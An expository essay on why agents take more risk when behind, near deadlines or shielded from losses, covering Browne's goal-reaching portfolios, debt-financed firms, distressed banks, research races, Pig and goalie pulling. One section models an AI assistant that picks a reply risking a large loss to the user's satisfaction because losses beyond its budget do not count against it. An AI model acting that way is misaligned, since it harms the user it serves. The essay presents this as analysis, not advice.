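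When the two options also differ in their averages, Chen and colleagues show that the switching line moves with the time left. Let the safe option gain $m_1$ points per unit of time and the gamble $m_2$. With time $\tau$ left, the agent should gamble if the points it needs exceed

$$\left(m_1+\frac{s_1(m_1-m_2)}{s_2-s_1}\right)\tau.$$

The expression in brackets is the switching point from the one-move formula, which was 5 points in the earlier example. If the agent can switch continuously between those two options, it should gamble whenever it needs more than 5 points per unit of time left. Being able to switch later raises its chance of success but does not change the position at which it should start gambling.

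### Reaching a sum of money by a fixed date

An investor who wants a certain sum by a certain date faces a similar problem, except that he can also choose how large his risky position is. Browne (1999), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, found the strategy that maximises the chance of success. Suppose cash earns no interest, the investor has wealth $w$ and a goal $g$, and he may borrow freely. *Portfolio Choice with Competing Precautionary and Accumulation Goals* (2026) restates the best achievable probability as

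$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{w}{g}\right)+\gamma\sqrt{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\tau$ is the time left, $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations, and $\gamma$ is the risky investment's average return above cash divided by its volatility. If the investment returns 8% a year on average with a volatility of 20%, an investor with $80,000 and a year left has about an 89% chance of reaching $100,000.

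As the time left shrinks to zero, his chance falls only to 80%, which is $w/g$. In the last instant there is no time to earn the average return, so the investor is in effect staking everything he has on a fair bet to win the missing $20,000. The gambler had the same chance at even odds, because his bets were also fair.

The formula also determines how much he must hold in the risky investment. If $\sigma$ is its volatility and $\varphi$ is again the height of the bell curve, the amount is

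$$\frac{g\,\varphi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(w/g)\bigr)}{\sigma\sqrt{\tau}}.$$

With a year left, the investor with $80,000 should hold about $140,000 of it, using all his own money and borrowing about $60,000. If he still has $80,000 with a month left, he should hold about $485,000, and with a week left, about $1 million. An investor with $20,000 should hold the same amounts, which are four times as large relative to his wealth. Once either investor reaches the goal, he moves everything into cash.

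The average return does not appear in this expression. It affects the investor's chance of success, but not the size of his position. An investor who cared how much money he ended up with would normally hold less of an asset whose expected return had fallen.

If this strategy fails, he is left with nothing. Browne showed that the best plan reproduces a *digital option*, a contract that pays a fixed sum if the market ends above some level and nothing otherwise. *Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* (2013) calls it "essentially an all-or-nothing strategy". *Hedging Goals* (2021) objects that the criterion may be too rigid for real investors because it ignores how much risk they are willing to take. The objection is fair, because someone saving for a house may well prefer to keep $80,000 rather than accept an 11% chance of losing it all.

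The very large positions near the deadline depend on unlimited borrowing and constant trading. *Portfolio Choice with Competing Precautionary and Accumulation Goals* limits the household's portfolio, which rules out the late gamble. If the investor can put only his own $80,000 into an asset with 20% volatility, which typically moves about 1.3% a day, he has almost no chance of gaining 25% on the last day.

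Rewarding partial success does not necessarily make an investor cautious. In *Optimal Investment to Reach a Financial Goal*, Liang, Strub and colleagues (2026) study an investor who prefers to reach her goal early and gets partial credit at the deadline for the share of it she has saved. In some cases she should put more into risky assets when their average return falls. She need not move entirely into cash even if their volatility rises without limit. Liang and colleagues explain that cash preserves her wealth but guarantees that she never reaches the goal, so worse markets can give her more reason to take risks.

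A more impatient investor also takes more risk in this model. She is more likely to reach the goal early, but also more likely to end up with only a small part of it. The model assumes she knows how the market behaves. Its results show which behavior the objective rewards, and actual investors may behave differently.

### When only the long shot can still finish in time

An agent may also turn to a long shot because its better options take too long. Carnehl and Schneider (2022), in *On Risk and Time Pressure*, model an entrepreneur who must solve a problem by a deadline. She can work on her initial idea, which may be fundamentally flawed ("doing"), or look for an alternative ("thinking"). Doing can produce a solution at any moment if the idea is sound. Thinking produces progress more reliably, but she then needs more time to turn it into a solution.

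If she has no reason to save effort and the deadline is far enough away, she should look for an alternative first and switch to her initial idea near the end if she hasn't found one. Suppose she believes the initial idea has a 50% chance of being sound. On average, a sound idea takes a month of work to succeed, and an alternative takes a month to find and another month to carry out. By their formula, she should switch when an alternative found at that moment would have only a 50% chance of being finished in time, which is about three weeks before the deadline. From then on, the initial idea gives her a 25% chance of success, compared with about 15% if she kept looking for an alternative.

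Carnehl and Schneider call this last period a "Hail Mary", after the desperate long pass in American football. In their model, it is inevitable for anyone who has not succeeded by then. It resembles the gamble of a trailing agent, but the entrepreneur chooses her initial idea because it is the option most likely to work in the time left, not because it has a wider spread of results. A late long shot is therefore weak evidence that a scoring rule rewards risk, unless there was still time to finish a safer option.

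If she wants to limit her effort, she may also work on the initial idea at the beginning, because a quick success would mean she didn't have to find another. If it doesn't work, she switches to thinking of alternatives, then returns to the idea shortly before the deadline. Carnehl and Schneider suggest that this explains why start-ups often launch a product before they have researched their customers. The early attempt uses up the time when an alternative would have been most valuable, so greater initial confidence in the idea can lower the overall chance of success. An investor can sometimes correct this by setting a tighter deadline, which makes the entrepreneur start looking for alternatives sooner.

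## Counting losses that the agent does not bear

An agent with no target may still gamble if it faces a *truncated loss*, which stops counting against it at some limit. Shareholders, for example, can lose the money they invested in a company, but if the company cannot repay its debts, the lenders bear the remaining loss.

### Owners who gamble with borrowed money

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, argue that nobody lends $100 million to a firm whose owner has invested only $10,000 because the owner would favour projects with a small chance of a huge payoff. He would keep most of the gains, while the lenders would bear most of the losses. They compare him to a poker player who has borrowed money at a fixed rate and can lose only a very small stake of his own.

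Suppose a firm owes $100 million, due when its only project pays out. It can choose a safe project that pays $110 million for certain, or a risky one that is equally likely to pay $160 million or $40 million.

| Average payoff | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders | $100m | $70m |
| Owners | $10m | $30m |
| Total | $110m | $100m |

The risky project is a gamble, but the owners should choose it because it makes them $20 million better off on average. If the firm owed only $40 million, it could repay its lenders in full even if the risky project failed. The owners would then average $70 million from the safe project and $60 million from the risky one, so they should choose the safe one.

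Let $V$ be the total value of the firm, $B$ the lenders' share and $S$ the owners' share, with 1 for the safe project and 2 for the risky one. Jensen and Meckling's general condition follows from the fact that the two shares add up to the total:

$$S_2-S_1=(B_1-B_2)-(V_1-V_2).$$

The owners gain if they take more from the lenders than the firm loses in total value. Here they take $30 million and destroy $10 million. If the two projects had the same total value, the owners would gain everything the lenders lost.

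Jensen and Meckling add that lenders who expect the owners to take the risky project will not lose by it, because they will pay only $70 million for the firm's promise of $100 million (ignoring interest). The owners then have $70 million in cash and shares worth $30 million, which is $10 million less than the safe project would have been worth to them if they hadn't needed to borrow. The owners therefore bear this loss themselves, unless the lenders are naive or someone else has guaranteed the debt.

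### Do failing banks gamble?

Deposit insurance is such a guarantee. Insured depositors have little reason to demand higher interest from a risky bank, so its shareholders can pass part of their losses to the insurer. Economists call it *gambling for resurrection* when a bank close to failure takes excessive risks in the hope of recovering. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, describe the view that distressed banks do this as common in the banking literature, and cite earlier economists who called such gambling typical.

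Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz's own data point the other way. *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (2020) studied US banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, each of which included a banking crisis. It counted a bank as distressed in a quarter if the bank was in the bottom tenth both for equity as a share of assets and for a measure of distance from default. Such a bank had a nearly 20% chance of failing within three years, compared with about 2% for banks in general.

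Outside a crisis, distressed banks raised their ratio of equity to assets by about 0.8 percentage points over the following year. They closed branches, cut staff and dividends, and brought in new capital. Their earnings became less volatile and their share of bad loans fell. During a crisis they also reduced their debts relative to their assets, but by less.

Ben-David and colleagues looked separately at the banks that later failed, because these might have behaved differently. These banks also shrank their assets and workforce before failing. Their equity fell sharply as a share of assets, but this was because they made large losses and mostly did not raise new capital.

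This is good evidence that the typical distressed bank does not gamble, at least in ways that show up in its accounts. It is weaker evidence that banks have no reason to gamble when others bear some of their losses, because other pressures may hold them back. Regulators watch weak banks closely, managers have careers to protect, and a banking licence is valuable to a bank that expects to survive. As Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge, distressed banks might have cut their risks even further if they had borne all their losses, and some banks may still have gambled.

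A better example of possible gambling comes from 2022, when rising interest rates reduced the value of US banks' assets by $2.2 trillion. A bank can hedge against this with contracts that pay out when rates rise. Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023) found in *Limited Hedging and Gambling for Resurrection by U.S. Banks* that more than three quarters of reporting banks made no material use of interest rate swaps, the main contracts of this kind. According to a summary from the Hoover Institution, the banks that relied most on uninsured funding sold or reduced their hedges as rates rose. Their shareholders would have profited if rates had then fallen, while a further rise would have hurt their creditors and the deposit insurer.

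These banks also had an accounting motive, because selling a hedge that had gained value let a bank record a profit immediately. That would appeal to a manager who wanted better-looking accounts, even one with no wish to gamble. *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (Granja, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the later paper that absorbed this study, drops gambling from the title and puts more weight on accounting. It reports that banks protected the accounting value of their assets while leaving most of their long-term assets exposed to interest rates. It also finds that banks had hedged only 6% of their assets with derivatives. Exposure was therefore normal even for banks with no special reason to gamble, so the sales of existing hedges are stronger evidence of gambling than the exposure itself.

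### Leaders who are losing a war

A leader may keep fighting a losing war for similar reasons. Suppose he will lose office if he accepts defeat now, but has a 20% chance of winning the war and keeping office if he fights on. If voters can do nothing worse than remove him, a heavy defeat is no worse for him than a light one. He therefore has reason to fight on even if thousands more people die and the country is worse off on average.

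Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, treat this as a problem of control. A head of state usually knows much more than the public about a foreign intervention and how it is likely to end, so voters struggle to tell a leader who is prolonging a hopeless war from one who has good reason to expect victory. Judging leaders by the result gives them a reason to avoid reckless wars, but also to continue wars they are already losing.

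Downs and Rocke's analysis is a formal model, so it explains why a leader might gamble but doesn't measure how often leaders do. Evidence of such gambling would be hard to gather, because a leader who fights on may simply be overconfident. The leader also differs from the indebted owners, who want as much money as possible. He is trying to reach a threshold, political survival, so his incentives come from both a target and a truncated loss.

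### A budget that cannot fall below zero

In these accounts, the firm and the bank each face one main decision. The agent that Jarne Ornia and colleagues study keeps making decisions until its budget runs out, and each reward or loss changes that budget.

Since the agent can't lose more than its budget $b$, a result of $R$ counts as $\max(-b,R)$. An agent with $3 that loses $10 records a loss of $3. If $v_t(b)$ is the average total reward it can expect from time $t$ onwards, then

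$$v_t(b)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(-b,R)\bigr]+\sum_{b'>0}P(b'\mid b)\,v_{t+1}(b').$$

The first term is the average of the next reward, with losses capped at the agent's budget. It favours risk because the agent does not bear any loss beyond that cap. The second term is the value of the remaining game, counted only when the agent still has some budget left. Since a bankrupt agent earns nothing more, this term favours caution.

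Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate the first term with an AI assistant whose user ends the conversation when his satisfaction falls to zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one. Suppose the user's satisfaction is 10 and the assistant has one reply left.

| Reply | Possible changes in satisfaction | Full average | Average with losses cut off at 10 |
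|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer has the best average for the user, but the assistant should choose the very detailed one. The very detailed answer's loss of 100 counts as only 10, so a larger loss would not change the choice. If satisfaction were above 50, enough of the loss would count to make the moderate answer the better choice.

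Three of their results describe how the budget and the remaining time affect the agent's behaviour.

An agent with a large enough budget is risk-neutral (Lemma 1), because no run of bad luck could exhaust its budget before the end. The budget it needs to be risk-neutral falls as the end approaches, since fewer losses can still occur.

Theorem 1 concerns small budgets and long horizons. The agent takes the action most likely to keep it in the game if that action's advantage in survival probability is at least

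$$\frac{g+v_{\max}-v_{\min}}{v_{\max}}.$$

Here $g$ is the largest immediate reward the agent might give up by playing safe, and $v_{\max}$ and $v_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest values of the remaining game across the budgets it might have if it survives. $v_{\max}$ rises as the game gets longer, because a longer game is worth more. If the difference between $v_{\max}$ and $v_{\min}$ does not rise as fast, even a small advantage in survival becomes enough to make playing safe the better choice. Jarne Ornia and colleagues offer this last step as intuition and do not prove it for every game.

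In the assistant example, the agent stops choosing the risky answer only when the horizon is long enough, with the reported threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. It has to be that long because asking for more detail, the cautious choice, raises satisfaction by only one point a round.

Theorem 3 applies near the last round, when the agent's budget is so small that almost any loss would bankrupt it. The agent may then choose the action with the largest average gain when every loss is counted as zero. It will do so if that action's advantage on this measure exceeds the budget plus an allowance for the value of future rounds. On the last move, no future rounds remain, so an agent with a small enough budget ignores how large its losses could be.

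### The coin game

Jarne Ornia and colleagues show both effects in a simple game. The player starts with $1 and wants to finish with as much money as possible on average. In each round, he chooses between a silver coin, which pays $1 for certain, and a gold coin, which wins or loses $10 with equal chances. The gold coin is a gamble because it averages $0, less than the silver coin's $1. The game stops if the player runs out of money, and he doesn't have to pay anything he still owes.

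We can solve the game with backward induction. In the last round, a player with $b$ dollars, where $b$ is at most 10, finishes with $b+1$ if he chooses silver. If he chooses gold, he finishes with $b+10$ half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages $b/2+5$. Gold is better if he has less than $8, and silver is better if he has more.

With two rounds left, a player with $2 finishes with $6.50 on average, whichever coin he chooses. A player with $11 should choose gold. If he wins, he has $21 and takes a silver coin to finish with $22. If he loses, he has $1, chooses gold again and finishes with $5.50 on average. Choosing gold therefore gives him an average of $13.75, compared with $13 from two silver coins.

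Now suppose three rounds remain and the player has his original $1. Silver takes him to $2, which is worth $6.50. Gold takes him to $11 half the time and otherwise leaves him with nothing, so it is worth half of $13.75, or $6.875. He should choose gold. The same calculation gives the following averages for longer games.

| Rounds | Gold first, then best play | Silver first, then best play | Gold once, then silver | Silver throughout |
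|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.50 | $2.00 | $5.50 | $2 |
| 2 | $6.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 | $3 |
| 3 | $6.88 | $6.50 | $6.50 | $4 |
| 4 | $7.25 | $7.25 | $7.00 | $5 |
| 5 | $7.72 | $7.63 | $7.50 | $6 |
| 6 | $8.06 | $8.06 | $8.00 | $7 |
| 7 | $8.50 | $8.50 | $8.50 | $8 |
| 8 | $9.00 | $9.00 | $9.00 | $9 |
| 9 | $9.50 | $10.00 | $9.50 | $10 |

The last two columns show why the gamble is a worse choice in a longer game. With $n$ rounds, choosing silver throughout gives $1+n$ dollars. Choosing one gold coin and then silver gives $11+(n-1)$ dollars half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages $5+n/2$. The two plans have the same average at eight rounds. In longer games, silver throughout averages more, because a player who goes bankrupt early misses the silver coins from all the remaining rounds.

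Theorem 1 gives the same turning point. With nine rounds left, a player who chooses silver gives up $3.50 of immediate reward, because gold averages $4.50 when he can lose only his $1. The next eight rounds are worth between $8 and $8.75 to him, depending on his budget. The theorem therefore requires silver's survival advantage to be at least (3.50 + 0.75)/8.75, or about 49%, and it is 50%. With eight rounds left, the required advantage is about 55%, so the condition no longer holds.

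Jarne Ornia and colleagues, who also tested several language models on the game, write that no rational player would pick gold with ten or more rounds. That is right for the first round, but the player can still have reason to gamble later. With twelve rounds, the player should take ten silver coins to reach $11, then choose gold with two rounds left. So a cautious start is poor evidence that an agent will stay cautious.

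More money doesn't always make the player more careful either. With two rounds left, he should choose silver if he has $10 but gold if he has $11. Losing the flip would bankrupt him if he had $10, but if he had $11 he would still have $1 to gamble with again. Lemma 1 still holds, because silver is always at least as good as gold once he has $14 or more.

### What a target would change

The coin player gambles even though he is maximising an average. If he had a target of $4 in the three-round game, he could reach it for certain with three silver coins and would have no reason to gamble. Without the target, his best plan starts with gold and leaves him bankrupt 62.5% of the time. He accepts that risk for a 25% chance of finishing with $22.

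Now suppose he starts with $100 and has three rounds. If he needs $110 to succeed, he has to use the gold coin, because three silver coins would bring him only to $103. If he wants the most money on average, he should take silver every time, because he can't lose more than he has and would bear the full loss from every bad flip.

His gambling is costly for whoever has to pay the rest of his losses. In the three-round game, he owes a further $9 each time he goes bankrupt, an average of about $5.63 per game. Subtracting this from his own $6.875 leaves the two of them with $1.25 between them, compared with $4 if he had chosen silver throughout.

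### When a loss limit makes an agent cautious

A limit on losses encourages gambling only if a loss can exceed it. If the gold coin won or lost $1 instead of $10, a player with $1 could lose everything he had, but no more. He would bear the whole loss himself, so he should always choose silver.

*Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for an investor who puts a fixed share of his wealth at risk. He wants to maximise the average logarithm of his final wealth, which already makes him cautious about large losses. If his wealth falls to a threshold, he has to stop and is left with a smaller sum. When wealth moves continuously and he might reach the threshold before the end, he should always risk less than he would without it. His wealth reaches the threshold exactly, so stopping never saves him from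 a deeper loss.

If wealth moves in jumps, an investor may do better to risk more. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the threshold is $100 and an investor who has to stop receives $90. With about $105, he could risk a large enough share that one bad step would leave him with roughly $82. He would then receive $90 instead, so he would not bear about $8 of the loss. Zhang and colleagues found this reversal only near the threshold and only when the sum paid on stopping was close to the threshold.

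An indebted firm can have an incentive to gamble even if its value moves smoothly, because its lenders may be unable to stop it before the debt is due. By then its value may be far below what it owes. Whether a loss limit will cause gambling therefore depends on how large a single loss can be and how soon someone enforces the limit.

### The model's simplifications

Jarne Ornia and colleagues' agent has one resource, which is both its reward and its means of survival. It knows the probability of every possible result and calculates the best policy without error. Real agents may have to learn the odds, and they can easily make mistakes when two options are close in value. In the three-round coin game, for example, the two opening choices differ by less than 40 cents.

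The model also defines survival as keeping the budget above zero, so it leaves out other ways an agent might fail or someone might stop it. It includes no one who responds to the agent's behaviour, such as lenders who charge more when they expect a gamble or regulators who step in when the budget runs low. The evidence from distressed banks suggests that such responses can outweigh the incentive to gamble.

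## Allowing for rivals who also choose their risk

An agent in a contest has to beat its rival's final score, and the rival can choose how much risk to take too. Suppose the agent expects to finish $d$ points behind. Its own score has standard deviation $s$ and the rival's has standard deviation $t$. The correlation between them, $\rho$, is 1 if the two scores rise and fall together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they move in opposite directions. If the gap between the scores is normally distributed, the agent wins with probability

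$$\Phi\left(\frac{-d}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2-2\rho st}}\right).$$

The expression under the root is the variance of the gap. As with a fixed target, the agent behind wants more variance and the leader wants less. Either agent can change this variance by altering the correlation between the two scores, without changing the spread of its own results. The table shows the effect when the agent is 10 points behind and both scores have a standard deviation of 10.

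| Correlation | Standard deviation of the gap | Trailing agent wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 15.9% |
| 0 | 14.1 | 24.0% |
| −0.9 | 19.5 | 30.4% |

The trailing agent should therefore try to act unlike the leader, even if this greatly lowers its average score. If its current course has a correlation of 0.9 with the leader's, switching to an unrelated course could lower its average score by up to 21 points and still improve its chance of winning.

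A trailing agent can sometimes set itself apart from the leader by acting cautiously. Suppose the leader is 5 points ahead and makes a fair bet with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the trailing agent makes the same bet, it is certain to lose because the gap stays at 5. If it sits the bet out, it wins 31% of the time, even though its own score doesn't vary. For the same reason, a leader can protect its lead by copying a trailing rival's long shot, even one that loses points on average. An observer who measures only the variance of each agent's own score would misread both choices.

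### Covering the boat behind

In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, Cabral (2000) applies this reasoning to research races. Two firms each choose one of two research paths in every period, and a firm moves up one step if its path works. If both choose the same path, it works for both or for neither, so the gap between them stays the same. If they choose different paths, their results are independent.

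Suppose one path works 50% of the time and the other 45%. When the leader takes the better path and the laggard takes the other, the laggard gains a step on the leader 22.5% of the time and loses one 27.5% of the time. The laggard falls further behind on average, but it would have no chance of catching up if it took the same path as the leader. In equilibrium, where neither firm can do better by changing its strategy alone, both choose at random, because the laggard could easily avoid the leader's path if the leader always took the better one. The leader chooses the better path more than half the time and the laggard less than half, so the lead tends to grow.

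Cabral proves this for a leader already far enough ahead to earn the maximum payoff, and only if the two paths are almost equally good. If one is much better, both firms should take it. The result also depends on having only two competitors. Cabral compares it to a sailing race between two boats, in which the leader "covers" the other boat by matching its moves. A leader can't cover a whole fleet. With many rivals, according to *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024), everyone should start with maximum risk, and only a leader with a large enough lead should reduce it in the final period.

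### When both players can switch

A rival who can respond makes catching up harder. *A Stochastic Differential Game with Safe and Risky Choices* (McNamara, 1988) studies two players who both control how much the gap between them varies. Each wants to be ahead at a fixed final time.

We can solve a simple case in which two players have 100 units of time left, neither score rises or falls on average, and each player can choose a volatility of 1 or 3 points. The player behind should choose 3 and the player ahead should choose 1, so the variance of the gap between their scores grows by 9 + 1 = 10 per unit of time, whoever leads. By the end, the gap's standard deviation is about 32 points, so a player who starts 10 points behind wins 38% of the time.

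If the rival always used the low volatility, the same player would win 52% of the time, because the rival would keep playing safe after losing the lead and the player could easily protect it. A rival who can switch starts to gamble as soon as it falls behind.

### Why the pattern can survive without a deadline

In Anderson and Cabral (2007), *Go for broke or play it safe?*, two players compete indefinitely, with no final result, and earn income at every moment. Each player's income rises with its lead, within an upper and a lower limit. The players control how much the gap between them varies, but not its average movement. Anderson and Cabral show that there is an equilibrium in which patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

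The limits on income explain why. Suppose a player earns nothing when 5 or more points behind and 1 unit when 5 or more ahead, with a straight line in between. If a player who is 8 points behind wins a 5-point bet, it will be 3 behind and earn 0.2. If it loses, it will be 13 behind and still earn nothing. A player who is 8 points ahead would earn nothing extra by winning the same bet, but losing would cut its income.

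Patience matters because the gap moves gradually, so a player far behind can take a long time to reach a position that earns income. A very impatient player considers only how income changes near its current position.

This differs from the earlier result that an agent with unlimited time should take the same risk everywhere, because that agent cared only about avoiding ruin, while these players are rewarded at every moment according to their position. A continuing reward with a floor and a ceiling can therefore make an agent gamble when behind and play safe when ahead, even without a deadline.

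The models give different results when the players are close. Anderson and Cabral give a condition under which both take risks until one of them is well ahead. Barilla and Gonçalves (2023), in *The Dynamics of Instability*, find a calm region in the middle, where neither player creates volatility. Their players divide a fixed income and have to pay for any volatility they create, as two political parties might when they stir up controversy. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, they can't both expect to profit from volatility, so at most one of them creates it at any moment. It is the player who is doing badly, because its income can't fall below zero. That player stops as soon as it reaches the edge of the calm region, so it usually ends up in the position within that region that is worst for it.

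### A leader who wants the other side to quit

A leader may also stop playing safe if competing is expensive and the rival can quit. In *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023), two competitors pay a running cost to stay in a contest. Success arrives at a random time, and whoever is ahead at that moment takes the whole prize. Each can advance at a steady rate or make a risky move whose progress is uncertain.

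The follower always takes the risky move while it remains in the contest, even if that move yields poor progress on average. If it played safe, the leader could do the same, and the gap would never close. The follower would be paying to stay in a contest it could not win. But it quits sooner when the risky move's average progress is worse.

If the risky move is no better on average than the safe one, the leader always plays safe. If it is much better, both competitors take it. If it is only somewhat better, the leader plays safe while its lead is small but takes the risky move when the follower is close to quitting, because a little more progress would then win the contest and a setback would still leave the leader well ahead.

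In this last result, the leader takes the risky move only if it makes more progress on average than the safe one, so the move isn't a gamble in the sense used so far. Liu also proves that the leader remains averse to risk whatever the size of the lead. A leader's risky move is therefore evidence against the usual pattern only if it was no better on average than the safe one.

### Contests that make everyone gamble

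Competitors may gamble even when they start level. Seel and Strack (2012), in *Gambling in Contests*, use casino tournaments as an example. Each player pays an entry fee, receives chips, and gambles with them until they choose to stop or run out. Players can't see how the others are doing, and whoever ends with the most chips wins the prize.

Suppose the casino's games lose chips on average. The players as a group would keep the most chips by not playing, but this can't be an equilibrium. If everyone else stopped immediately, the remaining player could play until they were one chip ahead. With a large stack, they would almost certainly get there before going bankrupt, and win the tournament. Each player therefore has to gamble to stay ahead of others who might do the same.

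Better odds can make the players lose more. Suppose two players start with 100 chips each, and each stack has a volatility of 1 chip per unit of time. Seel and Strack's formula gives these results for each player.

| Average change per unit of time | Average loss | Average playing time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 chips | 1.5 chips | 15 units |
| −0.01 chips | 8.6 chips | 860 units |
| −0.001 chips | 2.8 chips | 2,800 units |

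When the odds improve from the first row to the second, players lose a tenth as much per unit of play but keep playing more than fifty times as long, so their total losses grow. Total losses shrink again only when the game is nearly fair.

A player who starts with fewer chips takes greater risks. Suppose one player has 50 chips, the other has 100, and the average change is −0.01. The weaker player should continue until they have either 100 chips or none, and will go bankrupt 73% of the time. If they reach 100, they play as the stronger player does, so their overall chance of winning is about 13%.

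The gambling depends on players being able to respond to wins and losses. Seel and Strack point out that if two players had to fix their stopping times in advance, they would stop immediately in any losing game.

### The dice game Pig

In the dice game Pig, two players race to 100 points. On each turn, a player may roll a die as many times as they like, and each roll from 2 to 6 adds to the turn's total. A roll of 1 ends the turn and wipes out that total. If the player stops before rolling a 1, they add the total to their score and the turn passes to the opponent.

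To score the most points per turn on average, a player should stop at 20. The numbers from 2 to 6 add up to 20, so another roll gains 20/6 points on average. It also has a one-in-six chance of losing the $k$ points already collected in that turn, which is an average loss of $k/6$. The gain and the loss are equal when $k$ is 20.

This rule can greatly reduce a player's chance of winning. Suppose a player has banked 60 points and collected another 20 this turn, while the opponent has 99. If the player stops, the opponent will win on the next turn five times in six, so the player has at most a 17% chance of winning. Rolling until the total reaches 100 succeeds 37.5% of the time, and a player who fails may still get another turn.

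The player in front sometimes has to keep rolling as well. If a player who has banked 75 points and collected 21 more stops, they lead an opponent on 90 by six points. But the opponent then has a 59% chance of winning on the next turn by rolling for the remaining 10 points. Stopping therefore gives the player at most a 41% chance of winning, while rolling for the last 4 points gives them a 78% chance of winning on the current turn.

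Pig has no fixed number of turns, so a player has to estimate how many remain from the opponent's score. The closer the opponent is to 100, the fewer turns the player can expect, and a lead is worth little if the opponent is about to finish. Todd Neller and Clifton Presser computed the complete winning strategy in 2004. In that strategy, when to stop rolling depends on both players' scores and the points collected in the current turn.

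### How late hockey coaches leave it

Professional sport offers clear targets and experienced competitors, but the figures for pulling the goalie need correcting. Asness and Brown revised their paper in October 2018 after the statistician Michael Lopez found an error in the scoring rates. After pulling its goalie, the trailing team has a 1.97% chance of scoring in any ten seconds, not 1.18%, and its opponent has a 4.30% chance, not 2.58%.

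Playing the last minute with an empty net therefore worsens the team's goal difference by about a seventh of a goal on average, but it raises the team's chance of scoring the next goal in that time from 3.8% to about 10%. Backward induction in ten-second steps shows that a team one goal down should pull its goaltender with 6 minutes 10 seconds left, a team two goals down with 13 minutes left, and a team three goals down before the end of the second of the three periods.

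The correction moves this advice even further from what coaches were doing, which was pulling the goaltender with about a minute left. Asness and Brown estimate that a team with the best policy would earn about four more standings points over an 82-game season than one that never pulled its goaltender. In 2015–16, four extra points would have put two more teams into the playoffs.

The exact time is uncertain, but the conclusion that coaches wait too long is fairly robust. Even if a trailing team with a sixth attacker were 25% less likely to score than the data suggest, it should pull its goaltender with about 4 minutes left. Waiting until one minute is left would be about right only if the team's chance of scoring were 60% lower, and so hardly better than with the goaltender in place. Other models reviewed by Asness and Brown give times from under two minutes to about eight minutes before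 the end, but all recommend pulling the goaltender earlier than coaches usually did.

One weakness is that the scoring rates come from the moments when coaches chose to pull their goaltenders, mostly near the end of a game. Teams might score at different rates if the net were empty for six minutes, especially once their opponents had practised against it. Asness and Brown's model keeps the leading team's scoring rates constant, so it can't show how that team would adapt.

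Hockey coaches gamble when behind, but by this estimate they don't gamble enough. Other professional teams may not change their risks at all. *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* studied teams that met in two stages and found no support for the prediction that the side behind after the first would take more risk in the second.

### What weightlifters attempt

In most sports, researchers must infer risk from results. But weightlifters announce each weight before they attempt it, so their intended risk is on record. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) uses these announcements to study 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006.

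Each athlete has three attempts at the snatch and three at the clean and jerk, and the best successful lift of each type counts towards the final score. A heavier attempt adds more if it succeeds but is more likely to fail. Genakos and Pagliero calculate that, at realistic weights and success rates, any risk-averse athlete who cared only about kilograms would refuse to go heavier.

Stronger athletes tend to have better ranks and also attempt heavier weights, so comparing different athletes would be misleading. Genakos and Pagliero therefore compared each athlete's attempts within the same competition as the athlete's *interim rank* (place partway through) rose and fell. They also allowed for the previous weight and whether the athlete had lifted it.

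Athletes attempted at least 1.8 kg more when in sixth place than when in first, which is about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The extra weight shrank below sixth place, and from about eighteenth place down, attempts were no longer significantly different from those of a leader. This fits the incentives, because an athlete in eighteenth place is unlikely to win a medal even with a successful heavy lift.

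In a simpler version of the estimate, which gives smaller effects overall, the largest differences in attempts between neighbouring ranks were between first and second (0.40 kg) and between third and fourth (0.24 kg). First place brings most of the fame and sponsorship, and fourth place is the first without a medal. A general tendency to take more risk further down the ranking would not explain why attempts changed most at these two points.

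The athletes were also at least 10% more likely to lift a given weight when they were in sixth place than when they were in first. Genakos and Pagliero think pressure is the most likely reason, since leaders have every incentive to try hard. Someone who looked only at failed lifts might therefore conclude that leaders took more risk, when they actually attempted lighter weights.

This is better evidence than most studies of sport offer, but it doesn't fully test the effect of a deadline. The main estimates combine early and late attempts, so they show how risk changes with position but not whether that change grows as the last lift approaches.

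### Gambling to avoid a losing day

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation of why bettors chase their losses might also apply to these competitors. They proposed that people judge results against a *reference point*, such as the money they had that morning, and take risks to get back to it.

Horse racing is a useful test because a dollar won in the last race is worth no more than one won in the first. William McGlothlin (1956) and Mukhtar Ali (1977) found that bettors shifted from favourites towards long shots in the last race of the day. Some later studies found the shift so strong that a cautious bet, on the last race's favourite to finish in the first three, made money even after the track's cut.

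Since the track keeps part of every bet, most people are losing by late in the day. A small bet on a favourite can't recover a day's losses, but one on a long shot might. If that is why people choose long shots, breaking even is a target they set for themselves.

However, racetrack betting odds combine everyone's money, so they don't show whether the people who were losing made the riskier bets. People who stay for the last race may also differ from those who leave early.

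The weightlifting results are harder to explain by a dislike of being behind. If that were the main cause, athletes in eighteenth place should still take extra risks. But a lifter might use a medal as a reference point, and would then behave much like one who only wanted the rewards that come with it.

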